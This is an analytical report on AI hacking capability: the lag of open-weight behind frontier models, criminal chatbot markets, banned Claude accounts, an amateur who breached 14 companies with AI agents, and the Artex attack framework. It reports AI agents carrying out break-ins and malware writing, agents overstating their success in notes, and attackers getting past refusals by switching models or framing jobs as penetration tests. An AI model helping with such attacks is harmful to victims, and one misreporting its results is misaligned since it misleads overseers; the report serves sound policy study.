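For an attack on one valuable target, these price differences hardly matter. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, a human expert's 20 hours on The Last Ones would cost $2,000, so even the most expensive model is much cheaper. The differences matter to someone who attacks indiscriminately, because trying 10,000 networks would cost $850,000 with Opus and $11,900 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Such an attacker can also accept the weaker model, since only a few of those networks need to be easy to breach.

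However, the best open-weight models are not the cheapest. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* predicted that Moonshot's Kimi K3 would come closer to the frontier but cost much more than other open models. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed, so few people can run it on their own machines.

### Open-weight models since the jump of spring 2026

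AISI's study matched GLM-5.2 with closed models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished it in six of ten attempts and became the first model to complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its July estimate whether open-weight models would repeat this jump.

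CAISI reports that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts in the joint British and American test. That was less than four months after Mythos Preview first did. On average, though, K3 reached only step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a set of notes on NCSC guidance, puts the average for Opus 4.6 at 15.6 steps, so by this measure K3 was about five months behind. No published test shows an open-weight model finishing the network as reliably as Mythos Preview. The lag is therefore shorter when measured by an open-weight model's first success than by when it could succeed reliably.

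The gap was wider on the V8 browser exploits. The top American models averaged 76.2%, more than twice K3's score, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). GLM-5.2 had scored 24%. In August, GLM-5.3 closed about half of the remaining gap.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, combines several tests into one index. The best open-weight model on the index, GLM-5.3, matches the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before the spring jump. So although one open-weight model had finished the network that made Mythos Preview famous, open-weight models had not reached that model's level by Epoch's measure in the summer.

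The newest strong open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, may not have narrowed the gap in hacking ability. It was only 64 days behind the frontier in general ability when its weights came out in November. But Moonshot had removed hacking-related material from its training while keeping general coding skills, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company said it did not want to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The same article reports that China had just proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, which gives other Chinese developers a reason to do the same.

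We don't know how well this works. Z.ai's unplanned gains with GLM-5.3 suggest that some hacking ability comes with coding ability, and someone with the weights can also train the missing skills back in. Still, the general lag is now a poor guide to the hacking lag, and K3.1 Pro's general lag of 64 days probably understates how far it trails the frontier in carrying out attacks.

### How much ability fits into six months

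A six-month lag is a larger gap in capability when the frontier is moving quickly. AISI measures the frontier's progress by time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could do 16-minute tasks with 80% reliability.

If the time horizon doubles every d months and commodity models trail the frontier by g months, the frontier model's horizon is 2^(g/d) times as long as theirs. With a four-month doubling time and a six-month lag, it is 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as long.

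In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon for hacking doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. Data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a Lyptus Research study found a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking since 2024. The table shows how many times longer the frontier model's horizon is under each estimate.

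| Doubling time | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Even if the lag and the doubling time stay the same, the gap in hours keeps growing. Suppose the frontier model can handle one-hour tasks and the commodity model, six months behind, can handle 21-minute tasks. If task length doubles every four months, then a year later the frontier model can handle tasks of eight hours and the commodity model tasks of 2 hours 50 minutes. The ratio is still 2.8, but the gap has grown from 39 minutes to more than five hours.

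Faster progress also raises the ratio, and can do so even as the lag shrinks. If open-weight models' lag falls from eight months to six while the doubling time falls from eight months to four, the frontier's lead rises from 2.0 times to 2.8. It isn't clear that this has happened. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months covers nearly the whole period in which it saw the lag shrink, and at a constant doubling time a shorter lag means a smaller lead. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend, and AISI couldn't say whether they were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

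These estimates are also rough. AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the suite can no longer measure the best models properly.

A longer horizon doesn't translate directly into more successful attacks, because the gain depends on how hard the target is. On CAISI's combined score for hacking ability, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model solves a task 99% of the time, a model with that lead solves it 99.9% of the time, which is almost no difference. If the weaker model solves it half the time, the better one solves it 91% of the time. If the weaker model succeeds once in 10,000 tries, the better one still succeeds only about once in 1,000. The frontier model therefore adds most on targets of medium difficulty, and as models improve, harder targets move into that range.

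### The jump of autumn 2026

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, the hardened network that both Astra models beat, and had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps designed it to resemble the network of a company with valuable research to protect. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying that the models "blew through" the new tests the first time. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved Zero Energy in all 11 runs that finished, at a typical cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost less than half as much, and its quickest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

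In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result of any model on The Last Ones and came close to completing it, according to The Decoder. It still failed on Zero Energy because that network had stronger security and no planted route. Kimi K3's single success on The Last Ones is therefore weak evidence that it could break into a well-protected company.

The improvement was similar when Irregular asked models to attack current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the easy challenges and 15% of the medium ones, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% and 30%.

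An average such as the time horizon can rise smoothly while success against a particular target jumps from never to always. On Zero Energy, restricting GPT-5.6 Sol would have made no difference, because the model couldn't break in. Restricting Astra a few months later withheld an ability that no open-weight model had shown.

The result prompted the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warned all organisations that their risks had changed. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into the networks of some British companies, especially those that don't meet basic security standards. It added that such attacks would probably be detectable and that the test didn't prove AI could reliably defeat any hardened organisation. Zero Energy is smaller than most company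 networks and has no cloud systems or real users.

The NCSC based its 2027 forecast for open-weight models on a lag of four to six months. With AISI's estimate of four to seven months, open-weight models would match Astra, released in September, between January and April 2027. That is probably the early end of the range, since open-weight models seem to have taken longer to catch up with the spring jump than to match the models before it, and Moonshot is now holding back.

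### What commodity models can do now

Commodity models can break into a machine through a flaw that its owner has not fixed. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model* (Tsarimi, 2026) describes a test by the security firm Enclave in which this cheap model ran its own code on all 11 vulnerable targets. The runs that Enclave accepted cost $4.65 in total. In five cases the model got in by a route the testers had not planned, so the perfect score partly reflects accidental weaknesses in the test, though real networks also have accidental weaknesses. The model failed against all four targets that Enclave had fixed.

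Such attacks no longer require much skill. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on hacking puzzles, some of which neither novices nor fairly technical people had been able to solve using 2025 chatbots. With simple prompts and little supervision, the publicly available models solved each puzzle in under an hour, for less than $20 in all. Anthropic can monitor and ban Claude Code users, but if the measured lag holds, a downloadable model of similar ability will follow within months.

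Kimi K3 can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network. It succeeds in about one in ten attempts, so attackers with a foothold in 100 networks like The Last Ones could expect to take over about ten. An attacker targeting one particular network would need 22 attempts with Kimi K3 for a 90% chance of success, assuming the attempts are independent, but only two with the best closed model, which succeeds seven times in ten. Each failure on a real network also risks alerting the owner.

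Kimi K3 could not turn a published browser flaw into a complete exploit. GLM-5.3 has come closer, but its score includes partial credit, so it is unclear whether the model ever gained full control. In published tests, no open-weight model has broken into a network as hard as Zero Energy, or found and exploited unknown browser flaws by itself as Astra did. No model, including the best, has been shown to remain undetected for months.

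One recent result suggests a smaller gap than Epoch's six to seven months. In November, the testing company Vals AI found open-weight models almost as good as closed ones at breaking into networks, according to K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026). A DeepSeek model came in only slightly behind Daybreak, a hacking model that OpenAI offers to a limited group. Different tasks may well explain the discrepancy, since GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first on one of AISI's networks and failed completely on another. If Vals's targets are more like The Last Ones than Zero Energy, DeepSeek could be nearly as good as a restricted model against ordinary companies and still be far behind against well-defended ones.

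## What criminals buy, and what it lets them do

Tests measure what a model can do for a patient tester who gives it many attempts, but it is harder to find out what criminals do with models. The evidence comes from forum posts, chat logs that careless attackers left exposed, and AI companies' records. In 2023, sellers offered criminals special chatbots, many of which were poor or fraudulent. By 2026, criminals mostly wanted ordinary Claude and ChatGPT.

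### The criminal chatbots of 2023

Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums and found 14 services that sold a language model for criminal use. The earliest advertisement dates from 12 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out, and the number of listings for such services rose from two to 12 during July and August. The most famous service was WormGPT, which offered help with malware and phishing emails.

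Few sellers seem to have had their own model. Lin and colleagues identified the models behind several services by reading source code or watching network traffic, and most of the models were OpenAI's.

| Service | Price in 2023 | Underlying model | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | €109 a month | Unknown | Took the researchers' payment, gave no access |
| FraudGPT | €90 a month | Unknown | Took the researchers' payment, gave no access |
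| BLACKHATGPT | $199 a month | Unknown | Took the researchers' payment, gave no access |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | Offline by March 2024 |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | Still working in March 2024 |
| WolfGPT | $150 once | OpenAI's Davinci-002 | Stopped when OpenAI retired the model |
| Evil-GPT | $10 once | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | Stopped when OpenAI retired the model |
| FreedomGPT | $10 per 100 messages | Apparently an uncensored version of Llama 2 | Still working in March 2024 |

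These prices were low for the criminal market, where one ready-made worm (a program that spreads by itself) cost $399. But at least three of the 14 services took a customer's money and delivered nothing, and forum users said two more, DarkBERT and DarkBARD, were scams.

WormGPT's two known cryptocurrency addresses received 84 payments worth $28,325 in less than two months. That is a good income for one seller, but 84 payments is not many for a product that newspapers around the world wrote about.

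DarkGPT and EscapeGPT, two of these products, wrote working malicious code that went undetected by VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs. But a seller who repackages another company's hosted model can suddenly lose access to it. When OpenAI retired its Davinci models in January 2024, simply because they were old, three of the services stopped working.

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has the best record of what buyers thought, an archive of more than 100 million forum and chat posts. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) picked out 97,895 AI-related threads from November 2022 to December 2025 and studied 3,203 closely. Forum members were excited about these products, known as "Dark AI", and often asked for free access. But few described doing anything useful with them, and the researchers found no significant evidence of beginners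 succeeding with them.

In 2024 the apparent makers of one much-reported product gave up, explaining that it was just an unrestricted chatbot running on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model from 2021, and that ChatGPT could give the same or better answers. Customers noticed that the first commodity models sold to criminals were much worse than the frontier models of the time.

### From criminal brands to ordinary accounts

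Interest in Dark AI fell from early 2024, and forum members talked more about mainstream models. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) counted AI terms in nine fraud and hacking communities on Dread, a large dark web forum, up to January 2026. They found 968 matches for general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude, and 109 for criminal brands such as WormGPT.

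Hughes and colleagues later extended their study to 10 July 2026. From January, forum members adopted Claude in large numbers, as ordinary programmers were doing, and mostly used it for the same routine coding. Swindlers, who had sold nonexistent criminal chatbots in 2023, responded to the new demand by selling fake access to Claude.

*AI Security 2026* (2026), by the security firm Sophos, describes a wider market. Sophos researchers saw criminals selling keys that let a buyer use Claude, ChatGPT or Grok through someone else's account. A recruiter who had hired call-centre staff for phishing was looking for a prompt engineer, someone skilled at instructing models. Other sellers offered voice bots for telephone fraud and a service that uses machine learning to sort stolen data.

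Hughes and colleagues warn that security firms have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. Sophos sells protection against these attacks, but it reports that some forum members dismissed AI outright and that sellers mention Claude partly to make old products look modern.

Criminals would have little reason to buy access to a monitored model if they believed commodity models were just as good. The likely reason they still buy it is that open models take considerable expertise and computing power to run. Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel said in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (July 2026) that this was why hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT. Forum members in the Cambridge study also complained that the models they could run themselves were slower and much less useful.

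This weakens the claim that an attacker who loses one model will simply switch to another. Still, these criminals used hosted models when those models often helped them, and stricter refusals might have led them to switch. Security researchers at Cisco Talos found one such case in AI chat logs that attackers had exposed by mistake. Their study, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, reports that a model refused one attacker, who then moved to an uncensored version that did the job.

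The two studies differ on how well safeguards work. Talos found that they gave little protection. Hughes and colleagues found that from late 2024 forum members had trouble getting around them, and that the workarounds they did find usually stopped working within days. They conclude that safeguards raise the cost of large-scale crime even when individuals can get past them.

Much of the disagreement may come from differences in the data sources. Attackers whom a model refuses immediately leave hardly any logs, so Talos mostly saw people who had accomplished something, while forum members who complain are often the ones who failed.

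Police action against criminal services has had a similar, partial effect. Uren notes that Bumblebee, a program criminals use to install other malware, returned five months after police disrupted it in 2024, and another service returned within three. Yet when police shut down a popular password-stealing program in 2025, its customers had to spend time and effort rebuilding their attacks around something else.

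### Why established crews waited

The most experienced criminals were not the first to adopt AI. Axios attributes this to restricted access, high costs and little incentive to change tactics.

Hughes and colleagues mostly explain the last of these. Programming is a small part of most cybercrime. A crew can buy malware, stolen passwords and website templates, or rent a whole service from someone who maintains it. Dull work such as running servers, dealing with customers and moving money limits the crew's growth. Criminals also have no investors to pay for failed experiments. Many crews therefore didn't need a tool that writes code faster. Beginners in the Cambridge data often found a ready-made script more useful than a chatbot.

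This fits the Gillis' objection to adoption-capacity theory, that a group may ignore an innovation because it doesn't need it. But the forums also give some support to Horowitz's idea that an organisation's view of its main job affects what it adopts. In 2026, members of coding forums still argued over whether using AI betrayed their craft, while its use had become normal on forums devoted to making money.

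The early adopters were mostly in businesses that already relied on automation and earned very little per victim or customer. They used models to fill spam websites, run social media bots and write to the targets of romance scams. Some earned a few hundred dollars a week. AI also hurt these businesses. Google's AI summaries took visitors away from spam sites, and some romance scammers complained of losing victims to chatbots.

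By July 2026 the reasons for waiting had weakened. Axios reports that open-weight models were catching up with hosted ones, that underground markets sold ready-made AI hacking tools, and that hackers had learned to add AI to their existing methods instead of trying to automate whole attacks. The security firm Sygnia says a lone attacker used AI to finish in 72 hours what would normally have taken weeks.

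Sophos found the clearest example of an experienced criminal doing this. In May 2026 it discovered a device inside a customer's network on which about a dozen AI agents were writing malware and testing it against security products, including Sophos's own. The agents had built nearly 80 modules to try more than 70 ways of avoiding detection. In their notes, they claimed near-universal success. Sophos doubted that claim, but the work had taken days instead of weeks. The same operator later stole data and deployed ransomware.

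The main agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, which was about six months old by then and no longer a frontier model. Withholding the newest models would therefore not have stopped this operation. Closer monitoring of hosted accounts might have stopped it, at least until the operator could run an equally good open-weight model.

### What 832 banned accounts show

An AI company's records show what criminals ask a model to do, rather than what they choose to tell each other on forums. Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned Claude accounts covers March 2025 to March 2026. Anthropic's staff summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

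They then scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding up how threatening the user seemed, how much the model had contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Because the score is a sum, a user who builds working malware gets a substantial score even with no known victim. The score shows how worried Anthropic should be, so a higher one doesn't mean that an attack succeeded.

The share of the accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The typical account used 16 techniques in both periods, but attackers asked for more help with later stages of an attack. Searches for user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%.

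Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. For it to explain all of the rise, with the mix of attackers unchanged, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times as good at catching the riskier accounts, relative to the others. That is possible for a company that was building new detectors, but it is a big improvement for six months. Claude also improved during the year, so attackers may have asked for more because they could get more.

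Technical skill made little difference to how many techniques an attacker used. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports an average of about 16 for the least skilled users and about 20 for the most skilled. Skill also correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of its variation.

This suggests that a beginner with Claude can attempt nearly as many kinds of attack as an expert. But the two groups probably look more alike than they are, because Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail to identify the techniques. A beginner who asked for one piece of malware, couldn't get it to run and gave up would probably not be in the study. Two people can also use the same technique with very different results.

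Data that a provider draws from its own users have a further bias. Anthropic can study only the Claude users it caught, so the 832 accounts leave out attackers who used another company's model, ran one on their own computers or hid their purpose well. We therefore can't use these accounts to estimate what share of attackers use AI, or what share use frontier models.

An AI company can't tell from its own bans whether restriction works. Suppose Anthropic bans 100 attackers, and 60 give up while 40 download an open-weight model. Anthropic sees only that all 100 are gone. To learn how many continued, someone would have to find them again from the evidence they left on victims' machines, but Sophos says this evidence usually doesn't reveal whether an attacker used AI at all.

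### One man and 14 companies

The best-documented unskilled attacker is the hacker Uren used as an example of what commodity models could soon do. Researchers at OALABS, a malware analysis group, reconstructed his work from logs of his sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) summarises their findings.

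He gave short, vague instructions, such as "recon this", and left most of the work to Claude. It looked for exposed services, identified likely flaws, wrote code to exploit them and collected passwords and data. After each of at least 14 break-ins, Claude wrote a report on how it got in and estimated what the stolen data might be worth.

He was much less successful at avoiding discovery. He ran the agents, which he had apparently stolen from a software developer, on someone else's server. The server's owner found them, copied the working directory and gave it to OALABS. The logs included a CV he had asked Claude to improve, which gave his full name, education and work profile. He had also confirmed his home internet address to the agent while checking whether he had been hacked. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

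The logs don't show that he made any money, though he may have sold something without it appearing there. He asked how to profit from the data and eventually got a list of ideas, including extortion and selling access to the companies' networks. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* adds that he tried to steal about $4 million in cryptocurrency.

Most of the two models' objections came when he asked about making money. An honest tester has little reason to ask what stolen data would sell for. Criminals may therefore be easiest for safeguards to recognise at the last stage of an attack, after the victim has lost the data.

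One case doesn't show how common such attackers are, but Cisco Talos found several others in its logs. One knew little about programming but still got a model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic. He seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. The model objected only after it had delivered the basic tool, and he then had to argue with it over each fix.

Another attacker, who wrote notes in French, used AI to turn published research on a vulnerability called React2Shell into an automated system for stealing passwords. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that he scanned 9,180 machines and took passwords and source code from 54 of them (0.6%). Talos thought he was a mediocre programmer but fairly competent at running an attack.

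Talos concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI can do for them. Beginners built things that worked, but not well, and couldn't improve them, while experts built effective attack platforms and systems for finding zero-days one after another. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone on the forums using AI to find new flaws, but people who can do this have little reason to say so on an open forum.

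Anthropic's figures seem to contradict this, since skill barely affected how many techniques its users tried. Both findings can be right if AI helps beginners attempt almost every technique but helps experts complete more of them. That would be more consistent with tools and organisation multiplying each other's effects than with the scarcer one setting the limit.

Talos's logs come from people careless enough to leave them exposed, so they probably include too few professionals. Most also come from programs such as Claude Code and Codex, which people normally use with hosted models, so Axios's report that hackers mostly used closed models may partly reflect which logs Talos could find.

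### Skill and ability

Bruce Schneier, a longtime writer on computer security, draws a distinction between skill and ability that helps describe the man in Addis Ababa. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, published on his blog Schneier on Security in July 2026, he argues that computers have separated the two. In the early days, someone who could break into a computer had learned how. Later, "script kiddies" ran attack tools written by others without understanding them, so they had the ability but not the skill. AI gives many more people this kind of ability.

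Schneier worries about this partly because people who learn a skill usually also learn restraint. Any doctor knows how to poison someone, but doctors spend years in a profession with a strong ethical code, and very few become murderers. A person who gets the same knowledge from a model has had no such training.

He expects restrictions to fail because people will pass around small open models that are "just as good as the frontier models". Tests by AISI and CAISI contradict his claim that the small models are as good, at least for the hardest attacks. He thinks monitoring what people ask hosted models might gain a few months at best, which is roughly the gain that supporters of restriction claim.

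The distinction holds up well for breaking in. The man in Addis Ababa had the ability to break into 14 companies without the skill to do it himself. But a criminal business also has to stay hidden, bargain with victims and turn the proceeds into money it can spend, and AI has helped much less with these tasks.

In most of the known cases, the attackers failed to stay hidden. Researchers told Axios that many AI-assisted attackers left servers exposed or forgot to remove their prompts from malware. A model could have warned the man in Addis Ababa not to share his CV with an agent running on a hacked server, but he would have had to realise he should ask. We hear mostly about attackers who were exposed, and others may have used AI and stayed hidden, so these cases show only that using AI doesn't automatically keep an attacker hidden.

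AI has begun to help with negotiation. In a ransomware attack that Axios calls JadePuffer, one person used AI agents to write the exploit, steal the data and bargain with the victim. When part of the attack needed changing, the agent rewrote the code in 31 seconds. But the model may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, so a payment might have reached no one. Paying would not have recovered the files either, because the attack had scrambled them in a way that nobody could reverse.

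An experienced crew got more out of the same idea. Sophos investigated a DragonForce ransomware attack in which the criminals sent the victim a detailed analysis of the stolen files, including the legal trouble the files could cause. Sophos strongly suspects that AI wrote it. The analysis would have taken a person a long time to prepare, and the criminals already knew how to collect a ransom.

Money laundering shows little sign of AI. Sundriyal and colleagues divided the fraud business on Dread into six stages, from acquiring technical tools to cashing out. Of the 1,102 posts and comments that mentioned AI, 682 were in the hacking community, three were in the community about exploiting banks, and five were in the one about laundering money. Nobody in the laundering community mentioned AI until 27 months after ChatGPT's release.

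These two communities are small, but even relative to their size they rarely mentioned AI, which came up in about 1% of what people wrote about hacking and 0.04% of what they wrote about laundering. Laundering posts also drew more replies than posts about any other stage, which suggests that people were asking each other for help with problems. Some may have asked a model without mentioning it. But laundering also requires bank accounts in other people's names and accomplices who won't run off with the money, and a model can't produce either by writing text.

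But an attacker can leave some of the work to others. On Dread, 71.6% of users posted about only one stage of the business, and only 89 of more than 50,000 were active at all three later stages as well as an earlier one. The man in Addis Ababa had the option of selling his access to specialists like these on his list. If more people like him learn to use these markets, their lack of skill will protect victims less than his case suggests.

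Schneier's point about restraint also has to be adjusted for crime. Skilled criminals aren't restrained by medical ethics, but those who live off ransoms have a commercial reason to keep the data recoverable, because victims stop paying when payment doesn't get it back. An amateur with an AI agent may destroy a hospital's records by accident and earn nothing. Counting criminal profits would miss that harm, and the 14 companies lost their data whether or not anyone made money from it.

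Restricting the newest model would do little against amateurs like these. The man in Addis Ababa used models that were no longer at the frontier when OALABS published its report. Refusals and account bans on ordinary hosted models affect amateurs more, because many would struggle to set up an open-weight model.

The newest models should most help crews that already know how to hide, negotiate and launder money, like the ransomware operator whose agents Sophos found at work. These crews can use a better exploit the day they get it, and they have the money and contacts to buy access to models that a company has tried to deny them.

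## The Artex attacks of autumn 2026

In the summer of 2026, a programmer published Artex, a free hacking tool that works with almost any language model the user chooses, including Claude, GPT and cheap Chinese models. Criminals and state hackers began using it within weeks. DeepSeek Flash, a family of cheap commodity models, dominated on the attackers' systems that investigators examined.

The Artex attacks are the closest thing to a natural test of the substitution argument. Artex users could connect any model they liked, so their choice is good evidence of what they needed. Other attackers' choices are often weaker evidence, because their software may support only one model. The attacks still aren't a proper experiment, which would require a second group of attackers with cheap, unmonitored access to a frontier model. Nobody has observed such a group.

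### A free tool for any model

Artex is a framework that uses AI agents to break into computer systems. Its developer presented it as a tool for penetration testing, the authorised break-ins that companies pay for. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agents carry out each stage of the intrusion, from studying the target to copying its data. In an alert about Artex on 13 November, the FBI said that the agents need hardly any human help once they have a goal. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces the alert.

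The FBI says the developer released Artex in July on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Greig (2026) dated the release to August in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, but to July in a later article. The FBI says malicious use began no later than August, so abuse started within weeks of the release.

The Wall Street Journal identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer. On 8 October, after reports of attacks, the developer announced that Artex would become closed source and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. The developer later removed the code from GitHub. The FBI dates the removal to 8 October.

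By then it was too late to stop the tool from spreading. Other programmers had copied and altered it, and at least one Chinese company sells access to a commercial version. Lake's *ARTEX* (2026), written for the security firm Censys, reported 1,465 machines with an exposed Artex control panel in early November, and the FBI soon put the number above 1,600. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a larger count of 8,427 panels seen between June and late November, of which 7,596, or 90%, first appeared after the withdrawal.

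These figures don't measure the number of attackers. Some panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, and people who had read about the attacks probably set up others out of curiosity. The count also misses attackers who hid their panels. But the figures show that withdrawing a free tool is about as ineffective as withdrawing published model weights. Even if every copy of Artex disappeared, attackers could use something similar. The NCSC and its American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), together name seven other frameworks that attackers could use or have used.

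### The campaigns

The clearest damage was in South Korea, where attackers seeking money used Artex against financial institutions and took the personal data of about 67,000 people. Greig describes national scandals there and in Japan, where attackers also targeted financial institutions. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) reports that a criminal group it calls Storm-3358 began using Artex against the financial sector in October.

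The best-documented campaign is by Storm-0940, a group active since 2021 that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese government. In October it used stolen credentials for Cloud Backup, a service from the software company ConnectWise. Customers had given the service permission to enter their Microsoft 365 accounts, and the group used that permission to try to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 organisations. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the operation's speed to Artex.

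Most of the sign-in attempts failed. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports a rate of 2,900 attempts a minute and more than 111,000 failures on 11 October alone. Nearly 98% of the activity ended in a lockout, where an account blocks further attempts after too many failures. Most of the group's targeting in its wider campaign also failed, but it gained lasting, privileged access at many organisations, in several cases less than three hours after first targeting them.

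CrowdStrike, another security firm, found a group it calls Vapor Panda using Artex for espionage. The group attacked more than 200 organisations in October, according to ThreatRoundup. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that the group used DeepSeek together with another commercial model.

By late November, Microsoft had seen more state groups adopt Artex, including the Chinese groups Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon and several North Korean groups. US agencies hold Salt Typhoon responsible for breaching at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) says the groups it names used Artex to speed up work they already did, such as scouting networks and stealing passwords.

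The published figures for these campaigns count different things.

| Campaign | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean finance | About 67,000 | People whose data attackers took |
| Storm-0940 and ConnectWise | More than 2,250 | Organisations whose accounts attackers tried to enter |
| Vapor Panda | More than 200 | Organisations that attackers targeted |
| Salt Typhoon and North Korean groups | None published | |

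Only the first row measures completed harm. The rows may overlap, because security firms name groups independently and may give one group two names.

Officials have added little to these figures. The FBI's second warning, issued on 5 December, covered agentic frameworks in general, but named no victims and gave no incident count. CISA says it has responded to "numerous" incidents at federal, state and local bodies and at operators of critical infrastructure. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. American newspapers have reported Artex attacks on the CIA and two other intelligence bodies, and Artex was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission. Some people suspected Artex when Microsoft, several banks and the US aviation regulator had outages in mid-November,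 but *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence of a link.

We therefore know that Artex spread quickly and that attackers used it against important targets, but we can't estimate how much damage it did.

### Why attackers chose DeepSeek

According to the FBI's alert, DeepSeek Flash models dominated because they are capable enough, cost relatively little, and show no noticeable safeguards when the user presents the job as a penetration test.

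The effect of restricting Claude depends on why an attacker chose DeepSeek. Restriction makes no difference to an attacker who chose it for its price, because they would still choose it if Anthropic removed every filter from Claude. If an attacker chose DeepSeek because Claude refused to help, the refusal kept them from using a better model, and the harm prevented depends on how much worse they did with DeepSeek. The FBI doesn't say which reason mattered most.

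Price probably mattered a lot. Artex users attack many organisations at once, and in AISI's tests a long run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 70 times as much as one with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Amazon found that some groups ran models at other people's expense. Greig reports that these groups used Artex to steal customers' access keys for AI services, then used the stolen keys to run the models that searched for more keys.

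An attacker can also use such a key to run a hosted frontier model under an honest customer's name. Some of these thefts may therefore be leakage, although Greig, who reports Amazon's findings, doesn't say which models the keys opened. The NCSC likewise mentions both cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to hosted ones.

Price seems to have mattered more to the attackers than ability. Artex also works with Kimi and GLM, whose newest versions did better than older DeepSeek models in government tests. If attackers passed over stronger commodity models that anyone could use, many would probably have passed over an expensive frontier model too. This is the best evidence in this episode that restriction was irrelevant to these attackers. The evidence is limited because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash may not be the weaker model for this kind of work. The security firm Enclave called it the best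 hacking model the firm had tried.

The FBI's finding has other limits. In its alert, the FBI didn't say how many systems investigators examined or what share of them used DeepSeek. Investigators are more likely to get into the systems of careless attackers, and careful ones may use other models. Many of the known users are Chinese and might choose a Chinese model out of familiarity.

The alert also doesn't say whether attackers downloaded DeepSeek's models or used them through a hosted service. If they mostly used a service, its operator could watch for misuse and ban them, as Anthropic does. The attackers could then run the weights themselves, but the Cambridge study of criminal forums found that many criminals consider this slow and difficult. So DeepSeek might be able to hinder some Artex users in a way that American restrictions on American models cannot.

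### The same weaknesses, found faster

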